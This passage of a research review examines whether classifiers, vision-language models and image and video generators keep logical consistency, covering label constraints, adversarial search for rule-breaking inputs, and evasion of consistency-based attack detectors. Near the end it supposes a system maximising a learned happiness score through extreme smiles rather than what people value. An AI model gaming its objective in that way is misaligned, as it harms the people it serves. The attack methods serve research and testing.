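Wu and colleagues added a repair step called label compensation ("filling in" in the table). If no label in a group passes the threshold, this step assigns the one with the highest score. This leaves no incomplete predictions, although some of the new labels conflict with labels in other groups. Filling in accounts for most of the improvement, since it alone lowers the standard model's violation rate from 40.86% to 1.84%. Adding the LCP loss lowers the rate to 1.01%, or 0.93% when training also uses the repair.

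The benefit of the LCP loss is less clear for networks trained from scratch. Their violation rates were 55.13% with the standard loss and 77.98% with LCP added. Filling in at test time lowered these to 1.69% and 2.33%, so LCP was still slightly worse. Only the version that also filled in during training did better, at 1.27%.

The WebFace260M images differ from FH37K mainly in their source. They are ordinary face photographs, and FH37K itself includes some images from the same collection. The change of source also seems to have had little effect. If a contradiction makes all of an image's answers count as wrong, the two accuracies for the standard loss imply a violation rate between 36.9% and 46.7% on FH37K's own test set, and the 40.86% rate on WebFace260M falls within that range. So the classifier was already breaking the rules on images like those it was trained on, and unfamiliar inputs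 can't explain the high rate.

### Contradictions in CelebA and training with LogicNet

The training labels can also contradict each other. *LogicNet* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports 235 CelebA images marked both "moustache" and "no beard", 1,503 marked both "bald" and "receding hairline", and 139 marked as both bearded and not male. Together, these are less than 1% of CelebA's 202,599 images. Some may not be mistakes, since the annotators may not have counted a moustache as a beard.

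The team built CelebA-logic to test whether a classifier can learn consistent answers from unchecked labels. It keeps CelebA's training labels but corrects the validation and test labels. At least one label changed in 63,557 images, or 31.8%. The team checked only relations it classed as strong, meaning that violations are impossible in most cases. Some of these, such as the rule that women have no beards, are regularities rather than definitions.

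The group also enlarged FH37K into FH41K by adding 3,712 images, mainly to get more examples of rare attributes. The number of images labelled "bald sides only" rose from 161 to 1,316, and the number labelled "long beard" rose from 747 to 2,509.

Most attributes are absent from most faces, so a classifier that predicts "no" for every attribute scores 76.87% on the original CelebA test set. The LogicNet experiments therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on labels that should be "yes" with the accuracy on labels that should be "no". The same classifier then scores 50%. It also satisfies every rule that only forbids two "yes" labels from occurring together. But it would break the rule about women and beards on every image, because "no" for both "male" and "no beard" describes a woman with a beard.

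LogicNet trains the classifier alongside a second network, called a discriminator, which estimates whether a set of labels is consistent. Some of the discriminator's training examples come from an algorithm called Bag of Labels, which takes an image's correct labels and breaks a rule, for instance by adding "receding hairline" to the labels for a bald man. If the chosen rule doesn't apply to that image, the labels stay as they are and count as consistent. About half the time, the discriminator instead receives the classifier's predictions, always marked as inconsistent. Training rewards the classifier for correct labels and for predictions that the discriminator rates as consistent.

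The table gives balanced accuracy before and after contradictory outputs count as wrong, without any filling in.

| Training method | FH41K, ordinary | FH41K, adjusted | CelebA-logic, ordinary | CelebA-logic, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 83.88% | 56.71% | 80.89% | 77.94% |
| MOON | 88.02% | 40.68% | 87.13% | 74.76% |
| Focal loss | 75.81% | 22.38% | 76.44% | 75.28% |
| LCP loss | 84.93% | 64.54% | 81.91% | 78.07% |
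| LogicNet | 85.66% | 74.50% | 82.18% | 79.08% |

On FH37K, LogicNet's score fell from 83.65% to 71.55% after adjustment. The next-best method, a loss built from logical constraints, had an adjusted score of 58.19%. On the 600,000 WebFace260M images, Wu and colleagues report that LogicNet produced, on average, less than half as many contradictory outputs as the other methods, though they describe the remaining failures as "not negligible".

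The drops on CelebA-logic are much smaller because it has no groups of labels in which at least one must apply, so a missing answer can't break that kind of rule. MOON still loses 12 points because it readily predicts "yes", while focal loss loses only 1. Even small drops matter on this dataset, since all the progress on CelebA since its release amounts to 5.98 points. Two published CelebA models lost about 2.5 points when scoring included consistency.

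LogicNet is more accurate when its discriminator is trained on both the classifier's answers and the altered labels. On FH37K, adjusted accuracy was 71.55% with both, 65.94% with only the classifier's answers and 65.04% with only the altered labels. Twenty passes through the CelebA-logic training data took 3.6 hours with LogicNet, 1.78 with the standard loss and 5.32 with LCP. LogicNet's advantage depends on leaving the outputs unrepaired. When they are repaired by filling in, LCP scores 81.44% on FH37K and LogicNet 78.28%.

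### Road scenes and the ROAD-R requirements

Road scenes allow many more rules. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added 243 of them to a dataset of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. A detector draws a box around each road user or traffic light and assigns it labels from a set of 41, which describe what it is, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid two labels from appearing together. For example, a traffic light cannot turn left (*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). Others require that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist, or that every box contain at least one kind of agent. Together the rules allow 4,985,868 combinations of labels, about one in 441,000 of those possible.

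The team wrote the rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept only the ones that the dataset's labels never broke. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. The filter also removed "nothing moves towards and away at the same time", which some labels broke by mistake. Checking rules against the data can therefore discard a sound rule. It can also keep a rule whose exceptions happen not to appear in the data, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at once", which passed although some real signals show a red light together with a green arrow.

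The team trained six video models and checked their predictions at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. At every threshold, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, rising to 99% at 0.9. All six models sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green. Higher detection accuracy didn't bring fewer violations, since one model detected road events better than another at both standard settings but broke the rules more often.

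As with facial hair, missing answers probably explain much of this. The typical prediction broke about two rules, and a prediction with no positive labels breaks exactly two, one requiring an agent and one requiring a location. The share of violations also rises with the threshold, as expected if missing labels cause them. Giunchiglia and colleagues don't separate missing answers from incompatible ones, so the figure of over 90% is weak evidence of outright contradictions such as the red-and-green light. The figure also doesn't cover off-distribution inputs, since the models learned from the same collection of videos.

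### Category hierarchies in vision-language models

Vision-language models have no fixed set of labels, but a tester can ask several questions about the same image and compare the answers. Many of these tests use hierarchies of categories. A beagle is a dog and a dog is a mammal, so a model that identifies an animal as a beagle shouldn't also call it a bird.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) created roughly a million multiple-choice questions from six hierarchies for *The LLM Bottleneck*. For a photograph of a plant, for example, the model chooses the species, genus, family and so on in separate questions. Each question has four options, and the three wrong ones are the incorrect answers that an image-matching model rates as most similar to the picture.

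Their main measure, hierarchical consistent accuracy, is the share of images for which the answers at every level are correct. It differs from a violation rate because a model that always chose the wrong species, but gave that species' correct genus and family, would score zero without contradicting itself. But when the species is right and a higher level is wrong, the answers must contradict each other. The violation rate is therefore at least the species accuracy minus the hierarchical consistent accuracy.

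| Model | Images | Species right | Whole path right | Violation rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plants | 62.95% | 35.53% | 27.42% |
| GPT-4o | Birds | 87.25% | 81.96% | 5.29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Plants | 55.00% | 32.82% | 22.18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Birds | 75.04% | 66.36% | 8.68% |
| BioCLIP2 | Plants | 95.26% | 37.91% | 57.35% |
| BioCLIP2 | Birds | 92.94% | 55.80% | 37.14% |

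BioCLIP2, a specialist model that matches pictures of organisms to their names, recognised far more plant species than GPT-4o but contradicted itself on at least 57% of the plant images. So a model can be very good at the finest level of a hierarchy without keeping the levels consistent. The actual violation rates may be higher than these minimums, but the question format forces some of the contradictions, because when a model picks a wrong species, the genus of that species may not be among the options in the next question.

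Some of the models may not know the hierarchy. Tan and colleagues replaced the photographs with the correct species names and asked the same questions. Given the name of a bird, the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right in 63.86% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 98.81%. But GPT-4o scored only 42.31% on man-made objects, even when given the name, which suggests that those categories are unclear and that its poor score on photographs of objects is weak evidence about its vision. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plant questions raised its whole-path accuracy on plant photographs from 17.67% to 29.34%.

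The contents of the prompt can also affect consistency. In Tan and colleagues' tests, adding the complete bird hierarchy to the prompt was not enough to solve the problem. But *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) found that including the species-level classification made the other answers more consistent. To test whether a model's separate judgements agree, a tester should therefore ask each question in a fresh conversation.

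Several newer benchmarks report accuracy at each level, but this can't replace a check for contradictions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, become less accurate as the categories get finer. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models and found that accuracy fell from 0.72 for phylum to 0.12 for scientific name. A model with these scores might never contradict itself, since every wrong species it names could still belong to the phylum it gave. Rayeed and colleagues also had to skip one level for reptiles because a reference database had reclassified an order as a class in 2022. A hierarchy test should therefore state which version of the classification it uses.

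Free-text answers need more lenient scoring. If a model calls a Norway spruce a "conifer", the answer is correct but less specific. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du et al., 2025) gives such answers partial credit, and a consistency test should not count them as violations.

A classifier built for a single hierarchy can have a low violation rate. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs with fine and coarse categories. The classifier's fine and coarse predictions agreed on about 97% of images, although the fine prediction was correct on only about 86%.

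*Seeking in Space* (2026) measured how often current general-purpose models contradict themselves, though its questions concern spatial relations instead of categories. It asked 17 models linked questions about scenes they explored. The proprietary models almost never contradicted their own estimates of two distances when comparing them. But when a second question swapped the viewer's position with the object being faced, so that the correct answer was the mirror image of the first, the same models' answers were inconsistent in 10% to 37% of cases. Random answers would be inconsistent in 75% of cases.

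The benchmark's analysis describes inconsistency as a symptom of error, noting that no constraint failed when all the answers were right. This was guaranteed, because correct answers can't contradict a true constraint. The results on a route supplied by the benchmark are better evidence. Three leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, had overall violation rates below 2.5% on that route, which suggests that many of the contradictions came from poor exploration.

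The photographs in these hierarchy tests show real organisms and objects, and most come from public datasets that the models may have seen in training. They are no further outside the training distribution than the faces or the road scenes. An edited picture of a plant with one species' leaves and another's flowers would be a closer match to the missing corner (1,0). The picture would have no correct species label, but a model's labels would still contradict each other if it assigned a species and a family that doesn't include that species. Researchers would have to construct such inputs or find them by adversarial search.

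## Searching for inputs that make a classifier contradict itself

A tester can search for contradictions by changing an ordinary image in small steps, each of which brings the classifier's answers closer to breaking a chosen rule. This is called adversarial search. Suppose a network scores images for "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign", and the rule is "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The tester starts with a photo of a stop sign and tries to lower its "stop sign" score while keeping its "red" and "octagonal" scores high.

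### Turning a rule into something to maximise

Like the LCP loss for facial hair, the search needs a smooth measure of violation instead of yes-or-no answers. Fuzzy logic provides one by treating each score as a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and in one common version "a and b" becomes a × b. The rule fails when something is red, octagonal and not a stop sign, so the degree of violation is

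V = red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign).

If a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.95 for "red", 0.90 for "octagonal" and 0.97 for "stop sign", V is about 0.026. Its derivative is −0.855 with respect to the stop-sign score but only about 0.03 with respect to each of the other two, so the search mostly lowers the stop-sign score. If that score falls to 0.30 and the others stay the same, V rises to 0.60 and the yes-or-no answers break the rule.

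Backpropagation, which computes a network's training gradients, also computes the derivative of V with respect to each pixel. The search keeps the weights fixed and, at each step, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises V. Whenever the total change exceeds a limit, ε, the search moves the image back to within ε of the original. This method is projected gradient descent on −V.

The limit also affects whether a violation is an error. The answers "red, octagonal, no stop sign" are correct for a red octagonal badge, which is an exception to the rule, but wrong for a stop sign with imperceptible changes, which is still a stop sign.

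The choice of fuzzy logic matters too. Łukasiewicz logic, another standard version, defines "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1). For the same photograph it gives V = 0, and V stays at 0 under any small enough change, so the search cannot start.

For the maximum-margin cat and grin detectors, the product version leads the search towards the missing corner. The violation is grin × (1 − cat), and at the grinning cat, (1,1), following its gradient reduces the fur 2.7 times as fast as it strengthens the curve.

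### Rules about concepts that the network does not report

Many traffic-sign classifiers report only the type of sign, so a tester has no scores for "red" or "octagonal". In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose reading these concepts from the hidden layers with linear probes. Training the probes takes relatively few labelled images and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The attack then searches for inputs that violate, as much as possible, a rule linking the probes to the network's output. This position paper gives definitions, proofs and a plan for experiments, but no experimental results.

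The paper argues that rules shrink the search space. An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds as soon as the network no longer classifies it as a stop sign. If the rule is that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign, the attack may succeed without breaking it, for example by making the network classify the sign as grey. To break the rule, the network must classify the sign as red and octagonal but not as a stop sign. Every combination of outputs that breaks the rule is therefore also a success for the ordinary attack, but some of that attack's successes leave the rule intact. Adding concepts to the rule's condition can reduce the number of combinations that break it but never increase it.

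Every image that breaks the rule also hides the stop sign, so the smallest change that breaks the rule is at least as large as the smallest change that hides the sign. The smaller set of target images therefore gives gradient search no obvious advantage.

The argument is stronger for exhaustive search, which works backwards through the layers and keeps track of every region of activations that could lead to a violation. A linear probe divides its layer into two halves, and the search can discard one of them. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect this to make the search much faster. However, a region can split into many pieces when the search traces it back through a layer, so experiments are needed to determine whether the method is fast enough for large networks.

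They also expect rule-breaking images to be especially useful for retraining, and plan to test this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and ImageNet.

Another difficulty is that the probe itself may fail. Under the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", an attack can succeed by fooling only the octagon probe, while the network still correctly answers "stop sign". Dankworth and Schwalbe think that fooling an imperfect probe may often be easier than breaking the network's logic. A tester who finds a violation should therefore check which answers changed.

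### The pig, the airliner and the forger

Armstrong suggested that contradictions could also expose an attack, such as a picture of a pig altered so that a classifier labels it an airliner. Suppose the network also reports whether the image shows wings or fur. If the attack changed only the label, the network would still report fur and no wings, which contradicts "airliner". An attacker could fake those answers too, but Armstrong hoped that each additional feature would make this harder. If so, an attacker would have to change the image more to avoid a contradiction.

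Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) built a defence of this kind in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*. They turned logical rules into penalties like V, and their system rejected any image whose total penalty exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold to reject no more than about 10% of ordinary validation images. They also used the penalties to train some of their networks.

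The three datasets were ANIMALS, CIFAR-100 and PASCAL-Part. ANIMALS has 33 labels, including seven species and general features such as "mammal" and "flies". One of its rules is that anything that flies and lays eggs is a bird, which is true of the species in the dataset but not of insects. The rules for CIFAR-100 connect its 100 fine categories with its 20 coarse ones. PASCAL-Part has 20 kinds of object and 44 parts, with rules such as "a handlebar implies a bicycle or a motorbike".

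The table shows results for networks that learned from the rules, against attackers who knew neither the rules nor the network's weights. The attackers altered images to fool a substitute network, then tried those images on the real one. One attack was designed for multi-label classifiers, and the other, APGD-CE, is a standard attack with a more advanced search procedure. The limits on how much an image could be changed were 0.5 for ANIMALS and 0.03 for CIFAR-100.

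| Dataset | Attack | Correct, without rejection | Correct or rejected | Share of errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | Multi-label | 76.7% | 98.3% | 93% |
| ANIMALS | APGD-CE | 57.5% | 82.2% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-label | 51.6% | 60.2% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | APGD-CE | 52.2% | 59.5% | 15% |

Melacci and colleagues count a rejected attack as a correct answer, so their scores are not detection rates. The last column divides the gain in score from rejection by the share of images that the network misclassified without rejection. For CIFAR-100, many of those errors would occur without an attack, since the network misclassifies 40% of unaltered images.

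The defence worked much better on ANIMALS than on CIFAR-100. When an attack on CIFAR-100 changed the fine category, the coarse category often changed to match, so no contradiction appeared. Extra labels therefore reveal an attack only if they depend on different evidence. If the detector for "has wings" responds to the same pixel pattern as the detector for "airliner", one change triggers both. On PASCAL-Part, rejection worked better for networks that had not learned from the rules.

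Even on ANIMALS, checking the rules did not always catch an attacker who didn't know them. APGD-CE produced some images that the network misclassified very confidently, with predictions that broke the rules only slightly. A rival defence, which uses no rules and rejects images unlike the training data, was about as good on average when neither system had learned from the rules. It also rejected fewer unaltered images.

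When the attacker knew both the rules and the network's weights, the share of ANIMALS images that were classified correctly or rejected fell from 98.3% to 60.7%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 60.2% to 37.6%. This attacker included the rule penalty in the objective, so as to search for errors that satisfied the rules. Access to the weights probably accounts for much of the drop, since APGD-CE, which had the same access but didn't use the rules, lowered the ANIMALS score to 66.6%.

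Two other results bear on Armstrong's hope. Melacci and colleagues repeated the ANIMALS test with some of the rules about mammals and birds removed. More rules gave better protection against attackers who didn't know the rules, but there was no clear trend against attackers who did. Attackers who knew the rules still needed larger changes to the input to cause the same drop in accuracy when the network had learned from the rules. This held throughout on ANIMALS, but only for small changes on CIFAR-100.

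Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, separated the effect of knowing the rules from that of knowing the network. All their attackers had the network's weights and could change each pixel value by at most 0.004. The labels formed hierarchies, such as "bicycle" under "wheeled vehicle" under "vehicle", with 35 labels in the Pascal-VOC dataset and 116 in NUS-WIDE. Each attack tried to remove one label from the network's output.

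| Attack | Success, Pascal-VOC | Detected, Pascal-VOC | Success, NUS-WIDE | Detected, NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the label, ignore the rest | 100% | 71.9% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Switch off the label, hold the rest fixed | 99.1% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 84.2% |
| Switch off related labels too, hold the rest fixed | 100% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |

The detection rates include only successful attacks. Holding the other labels fixed almost certainly causes a contradiction, because the network then outputs "wheeled vehicle" without "bicycle" or any other kind of wheeled vehicle. When the attacker also switched off the labels that depended on "bicycle", the check never detected the attack. The result was the same for two other networks.

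Faking the extra labels also seems to have made the attack little harder. Before counting detections, Mahmood and Elhamifar found roughly similar success rates for all the attacks across the range of pixel changes they tried. So the results for the varied rules in ANIMALS give some support to Armstrong's prediction that a complete forgery is harder, but the results for these hierarchies give very little. The classifier probably uses much the same pixels to recognize a bicycle's parent labels as it does for "bicycle" itself, whereas a convincing zebra needs stripes and hooves.

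Using contradictions as an alarm also requires a classifier that rarely contradicts itself on ordinary images. The facial-hair classifier with the standard loss broke a rule on 41% of ordinary photographs, so an alarm for every contradiction would have been useless there.

### Learning to recognise combinations that the data lack

The product version of V multiplies separate concept scores, which can give a poor estimate of whether a rule is broken when the concepts depend on each other. A network could learn to detect violations directly, but it would need examples of them, and the training data may contain none. If the network is trained only on images that satisfy the rule, it can get a perfect training score by always outputting "satisfied".

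Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *When Rule Violations Are Rare*, get around this by combining the internal features of different images into what they call chimeras. For the rule "a grin implies a cat", a small network receives two sets of features, one for judging "grin" and one for judging "cat". During training, the first set might come from a photograph of a grinning cat and the second from one of an empty room. The labels are "grin" and "no cat", so the correct answer for the chimera is "broken", even though neither photograph breaks the rule. When the trained network judges a new image, both sets of features come from that image.

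The team measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal case. Random scoring would give 0.5. CLEVRER contains simple videos of colliding objects, OpenImages contains photographs, and VidOR contains videos of everyday scenes.

| Dataset | Number of rules | Multiplying concept scores | Training on ordinary images only | Training with chimeras |
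|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 26 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| OpenImages | 16 | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.899 |
| VidOR | 35 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

Most of the gain comes from the chimeras. The full method splits each rule into parts and trains a small network for each part, but a single network per rule, also trained with chimeras, did almost as well, at 0.829, 0.893 and 0.708. Multiplying the scores is sometimes enough, and reached 0.9995 on still images of simple shapes, where the concepts are nearly independent.

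These tests measure whether a scene breaks a rule, not whether a classifier's answers contradict each other, and many of the rules only describe regularities in the data. Under one OpenImages rule, a land vehicle implies both a bicycle and a car, so a correctly labelled picture of a lone bus breaks it. Ascárate and colleagues warn that rules extracted from biased data can make legitimate but uncommon cases look anomalous. Good scores on natural exceptions also don't show that the method would catch a forged airliner, because an attacker can search for images that fool the small network too.

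Chimeras may be more useful for finding ambiguous inputs. Ascárate and colleagues trained a network to recognise digits that are both 1 and 7, although no digit is labelled as both. Among real sevens, the network gave the highest scores to those that look most like a 1. A tester could use such a ranking to choose starting images for an adversarial search.

### Optimised inputs and vague concepts

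Armstrong was optimistic about the pig because pigs and airliners are sharply distinct in the real world, which makes the question clear. He was more worried about algorithms optimising a learned concept, especially a poorly defined one such as "human happiness".

A system that chooses actions to maximise its own happiness score can find such inputs without an attacker, because it searches through possible situations much as an attacker searches through images. For the grin detector with the score 2·curve − 1, maximising the score means strengthening the curve without limit, and adding fur does not raise it. At (10,0) the grin score is 19, compared with 1 for a real grinning cat, while the cat detector still outputs "no cat". A happiness detector trained on smiling people could likewise give its highest score to a situation that produces extreme smiles and little else that people value.

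A tester can list rules that such an input would break for pigs and airliners, but it is hard to find any for happiness. "Happy people smile" and "happy people have friends" both have exceptions, so they can't serve as constraints. Adding them as penalties wouldn't solve the problem either, because a system that maximises its happiness score minus a penalty for broken rules has the same kind of objective as Melacci and colleagues' informed attacker, who looked for errors that break none of the rules. But an attacker can set each pixel freely, whereas a system acting in the world can reach only some situations. How much protection this gives depends on what the system can do.

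Armstrong later proposed concept extrapolation, which extends a concept safely from the narrow setting where it was learned to a more general one. The system must first detect that features that used to occur together no longer do. It then constructs several versions of the concept that all fit the original data, and either acts cautiously under all of them or has a person choose.

One of his illustrations uses photographs of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". A classifier can fit these by using either the face or the word. Given unlabelled pictures in which the two disagree, the system should produce both classifiers, and a person can then say which was meant. For the cat detectors, the same procedure would produce "fur > 0.5" and "curve + fur > 0.5" and detect that they disagree at (1,0). A person would then say whether the object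 there is a cat.

One objection is that the system may not construct the right version, since a finite dataset leaves far more possibilities than any system can list. Caution also limits what the system can do, because the more versions it has to satisfy, the fewer actions are acceptable under all of them. Finally, the method relies on a collection of examples where the versions disagree, and an optimiser may create situations unlike any of them. Adversarial search could help with this last problem, since a tester can search for inputs that maximise the disagreement between two versions, just as they can for inputs that maximise the violation of a rule.

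Asking a person works well for smiling faces because people know what the label was supposed to mean. But there may be no settled answer about what counts as happiness in a situation that nobody has experienced. Concept extrapolation can still be useful by showing that the question is open before the system acts on one answer.

### What a successful search proves

One image that breaks a constraint disproves the claim that the classifier satisfies that constraint on every input within the search limit. It does not show how often violations occur in use, because the search selects for violations. If a search succeeds from 99% of its starting images, then 99% of them have a violation nearby, but the violation rate on the starting images themselves could still be zero.

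Violations can be close to almost every image and still be rare because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A random change moves the image in any chosen direction by only about 1/388 of the change's total length, since 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. If the boundary of the violating region is nearly flat, a random change typically has to be hundreds of times longer than a directed one to cross it. Camera noise may therefore never cause a violation that gradient search finds in a few steps.

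To estimate how often a classifier contradicts itself in ordinary use, a tester has to sample ordinary inputs. That rate is a poor guide if someone may attack the system or another system will optimise against its outputs, because the inputs will no longer be ordinary. The same applies to sequence models. For example, an adversary may choose chess moves that lead a model to reply with an illegal move.

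A failed search proves much less than a successful one. On the ANIMALS network trained without the rules, the Square attack, which uses only the network's output scores, left 96.3% of the images correctly classified. APGD-T, which uses gradients, left 12.9% under the same limit on how much each image could change. A tester who had tried only Square might have called the network robust. A report of a failed search should therefore state the attack, the limit on the change, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the search used the rules. Proving that no violation exists within the limit requires a method that covers every input there, and such proofs are difficult for large networks.

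## Testing image and video generators for impossible scenes

An image or video generator makes its own pictures, so a tester can draw many samples and count those that break a rule every training example obeyed. Any such sample is off-distribution. Testing a classifier requires finding or building unusual pictures, because a classifier can contradict itself only on an input that someone supplies.

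Generators output pixels instead of labels, so what a picture shows has to be worked out before the rule can be checked. A program can measure the objects in simple artificial scenes, but realistic scenes need human raters or another AI model, whose mistakes affect the measured violation rate.

A generator can also have a low violation rate because its output lacks variety. If it drew the same grinning cat every time, it would never break a rule. Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, measured this trade-off on 187 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. They trained the networks only on handwritten digits, then checked how many new digits and mathematical symbols each one could rebuild. The first network to reach 99.5% of the digits also rebuilt about 30% of the symbols. The first to reject 95% of the symbols rebuilt only about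 60% of the digits. These networks were small, and the test measured what they could represent, not how often they would generate it. Still, anyone comparing two generators by violation rate should also check that they cover the training data equally well.

### Samples that fall between real clusters

Many image generators are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images at many levels, often 1,000, and the network learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

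Predicting the noise amounts to learning the score function, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x).

The score at each point x gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest, so following it leads towards likely images. Each noise level has its own score function. The score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, up to a scale factor.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) first trained diffusion models on single numbers from three narrow clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. Near one cluster with centre μ, the score is (μ − x)/σ², which points towards the centre. Between two clusters, μ becomes an average of the two centres, weighted by how likely x is to belong to each. This average is 1.02 at x = 1.49 and 1.98 at x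 = 1.51, so the score jumps from about −189 to +189.

The trained network learned a smoother curve than the true score. The difference was clearest in the last 20 or so steps, when little noise remains and the true score's jump is sharpest. Around the midpoint, the smoothed score pushes samples too weakly, so some end up between the clusters, where the real data have almost no probability. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation. When they replaced the learned score with the true one, no samples landed in the gap, so the error in the learned score was responsible.

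Samples in the gap became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps and greater distance between clusters. Reports of violation rates should therefore include the number of sampling steps. In a second test, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples appeared only between nearest-neighbour clusters.

Interpolating between feature values would not produce a grin without a cat, because the missing corner (1,0) lies outside the triangle formed by the three training points. But a network can also interpolate between its internal representations of two images, and the result may be a new combination of parts.

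The team's shapes experiment seems to show this. Each training image had three columns. A triangle could appear only in the first, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with probability one half. No training image contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the trained model's images did. In a two-dimensional map of the network's internal vectors, images with a square near the top formed one group and images with a square near the bottom formed another. Generated images with squares in both places lay between the two groups. This fits the explanation well, but it is only suggestive because maps of this type can distort distances.

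Aithal and colleagues then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Of the generated hands they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. They labelled these images to test a detector, so the counts are a poor estimate of how often the model gets the number of fingers wrong. The photographs also showed people opening and closing their fingers, so an extra finger is clearer evidence of an error than a missing one, which may only be folded. They offer the link to mode interpolation as a hypothesis, based mainly on the analogy with the two squares.

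Their detector tracks how the model's prediction of the finished image changes from step to step. The prediction settles for ordinary samples but keeps changing for samples between clusters. Discarding the samples with the most variable predictions removed 95% of the impossible shape images and kept 95% of the others. If 5% of the images broke the rule before filtering, about 0.3% of the remaining images would break it. On the hands, the detector removed 80% of the bad images and kept 81% of the good ones.

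Without such a filter, violations can build up when models learn from generated images. The share of images with repeated shapes grew exponentially as the team trained each new model on the previous model's output.

### Coarse rules and exact rules

A generator either follows or breaks a rule such as "no image has two squares." Other rules link quantities, and a generator can follow them roughly but not exactly. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* They started from pictures by two large generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Flux.1 Dev, in which shadows pointed the wrong way and reflections didn't match the objects being reflected. These were selected examples, so the team built four artificial tasks in which a program could measure every image.

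In the first task, each picture contains a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on one straight line. If the pole is 8 pixels tall and the sun is 20 pixels to the left of its top and 10 pixels above it, the shadow must be 16 pixels long.

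The team trained a separate diffusion model on each task and generated 2,000 images from each model. The R² in the last column measures how closely the generated images follow a straight-line relation between the measured quantities. It is close to 1 for the training images.

| Scene | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Images missing an element | Images breaking the coarse rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
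| Sun, pole, shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Shadow length fits the sun's position | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | The nearer one is longer | Lengths fit the distances | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | One radius is √2 times the other | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Two squares | The upper one is smaller | The lower side is 1.5 times the upper | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

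Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn coarse rules but not exact ones. The models' success on coarse rules depends on which images are counted. The program checked the rules only on images in which it could find every element. But every training image contained a sun, a pole and a shadow, so an image missing any of these also breaks a rule of the training data. If the excluded images count as violations, the violation rate is between 25% and 42%. Some of them may contain all the elements in slightly wrong colours, since the program finds each element by its colour.

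How severe the failure on exact rules appears also depends on the measure. Only 10 of the sun-and-shadow images came within 1% of the correct ratio, but that tolerance is too strict for images 32 pixels wide, where 1% of a 16-pixel shadow is about a sixth of a pixel. R² is a fairer measure because the training images, which have the same resolution, still score close to 1. The overall pattern held for larger images, bigger training sets and other network designs.

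The team also proves that a simplified diffusion model keeps a constant error on an exact rule. In the proof, an image consists of separate patches, and the lengths of the first two must add up to 1. The network processes each patch without access to the others, so it cannot adjust one length to fit the other. Real image networks combine information across the picture. Han and colleagues describe the result as a conflict between the training objective and the rule, but a model that minimised the objective perfectly would learn the whole distribution, including the rule. The theorem therefore applies more to networks with restricted access to the image than to diffusion training in general.

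### Video models and the laws of motion

The exact rules for video include the laws of motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether diffusion models can learn these laws from simulated videos. They trained every video model from scratch, because testers need to know what data a model was trained on to tell whether a test lies outside its training range.

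In the simplest videos, a ball moves at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball flies sideways and falls. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to determine the motion, and predicts the rest of the 32-frame video. A program measures the speed of each ball and compares it with its speed in the simulator.

Within the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012, while the measuring program had an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos. When the ball's size and speed were outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high.

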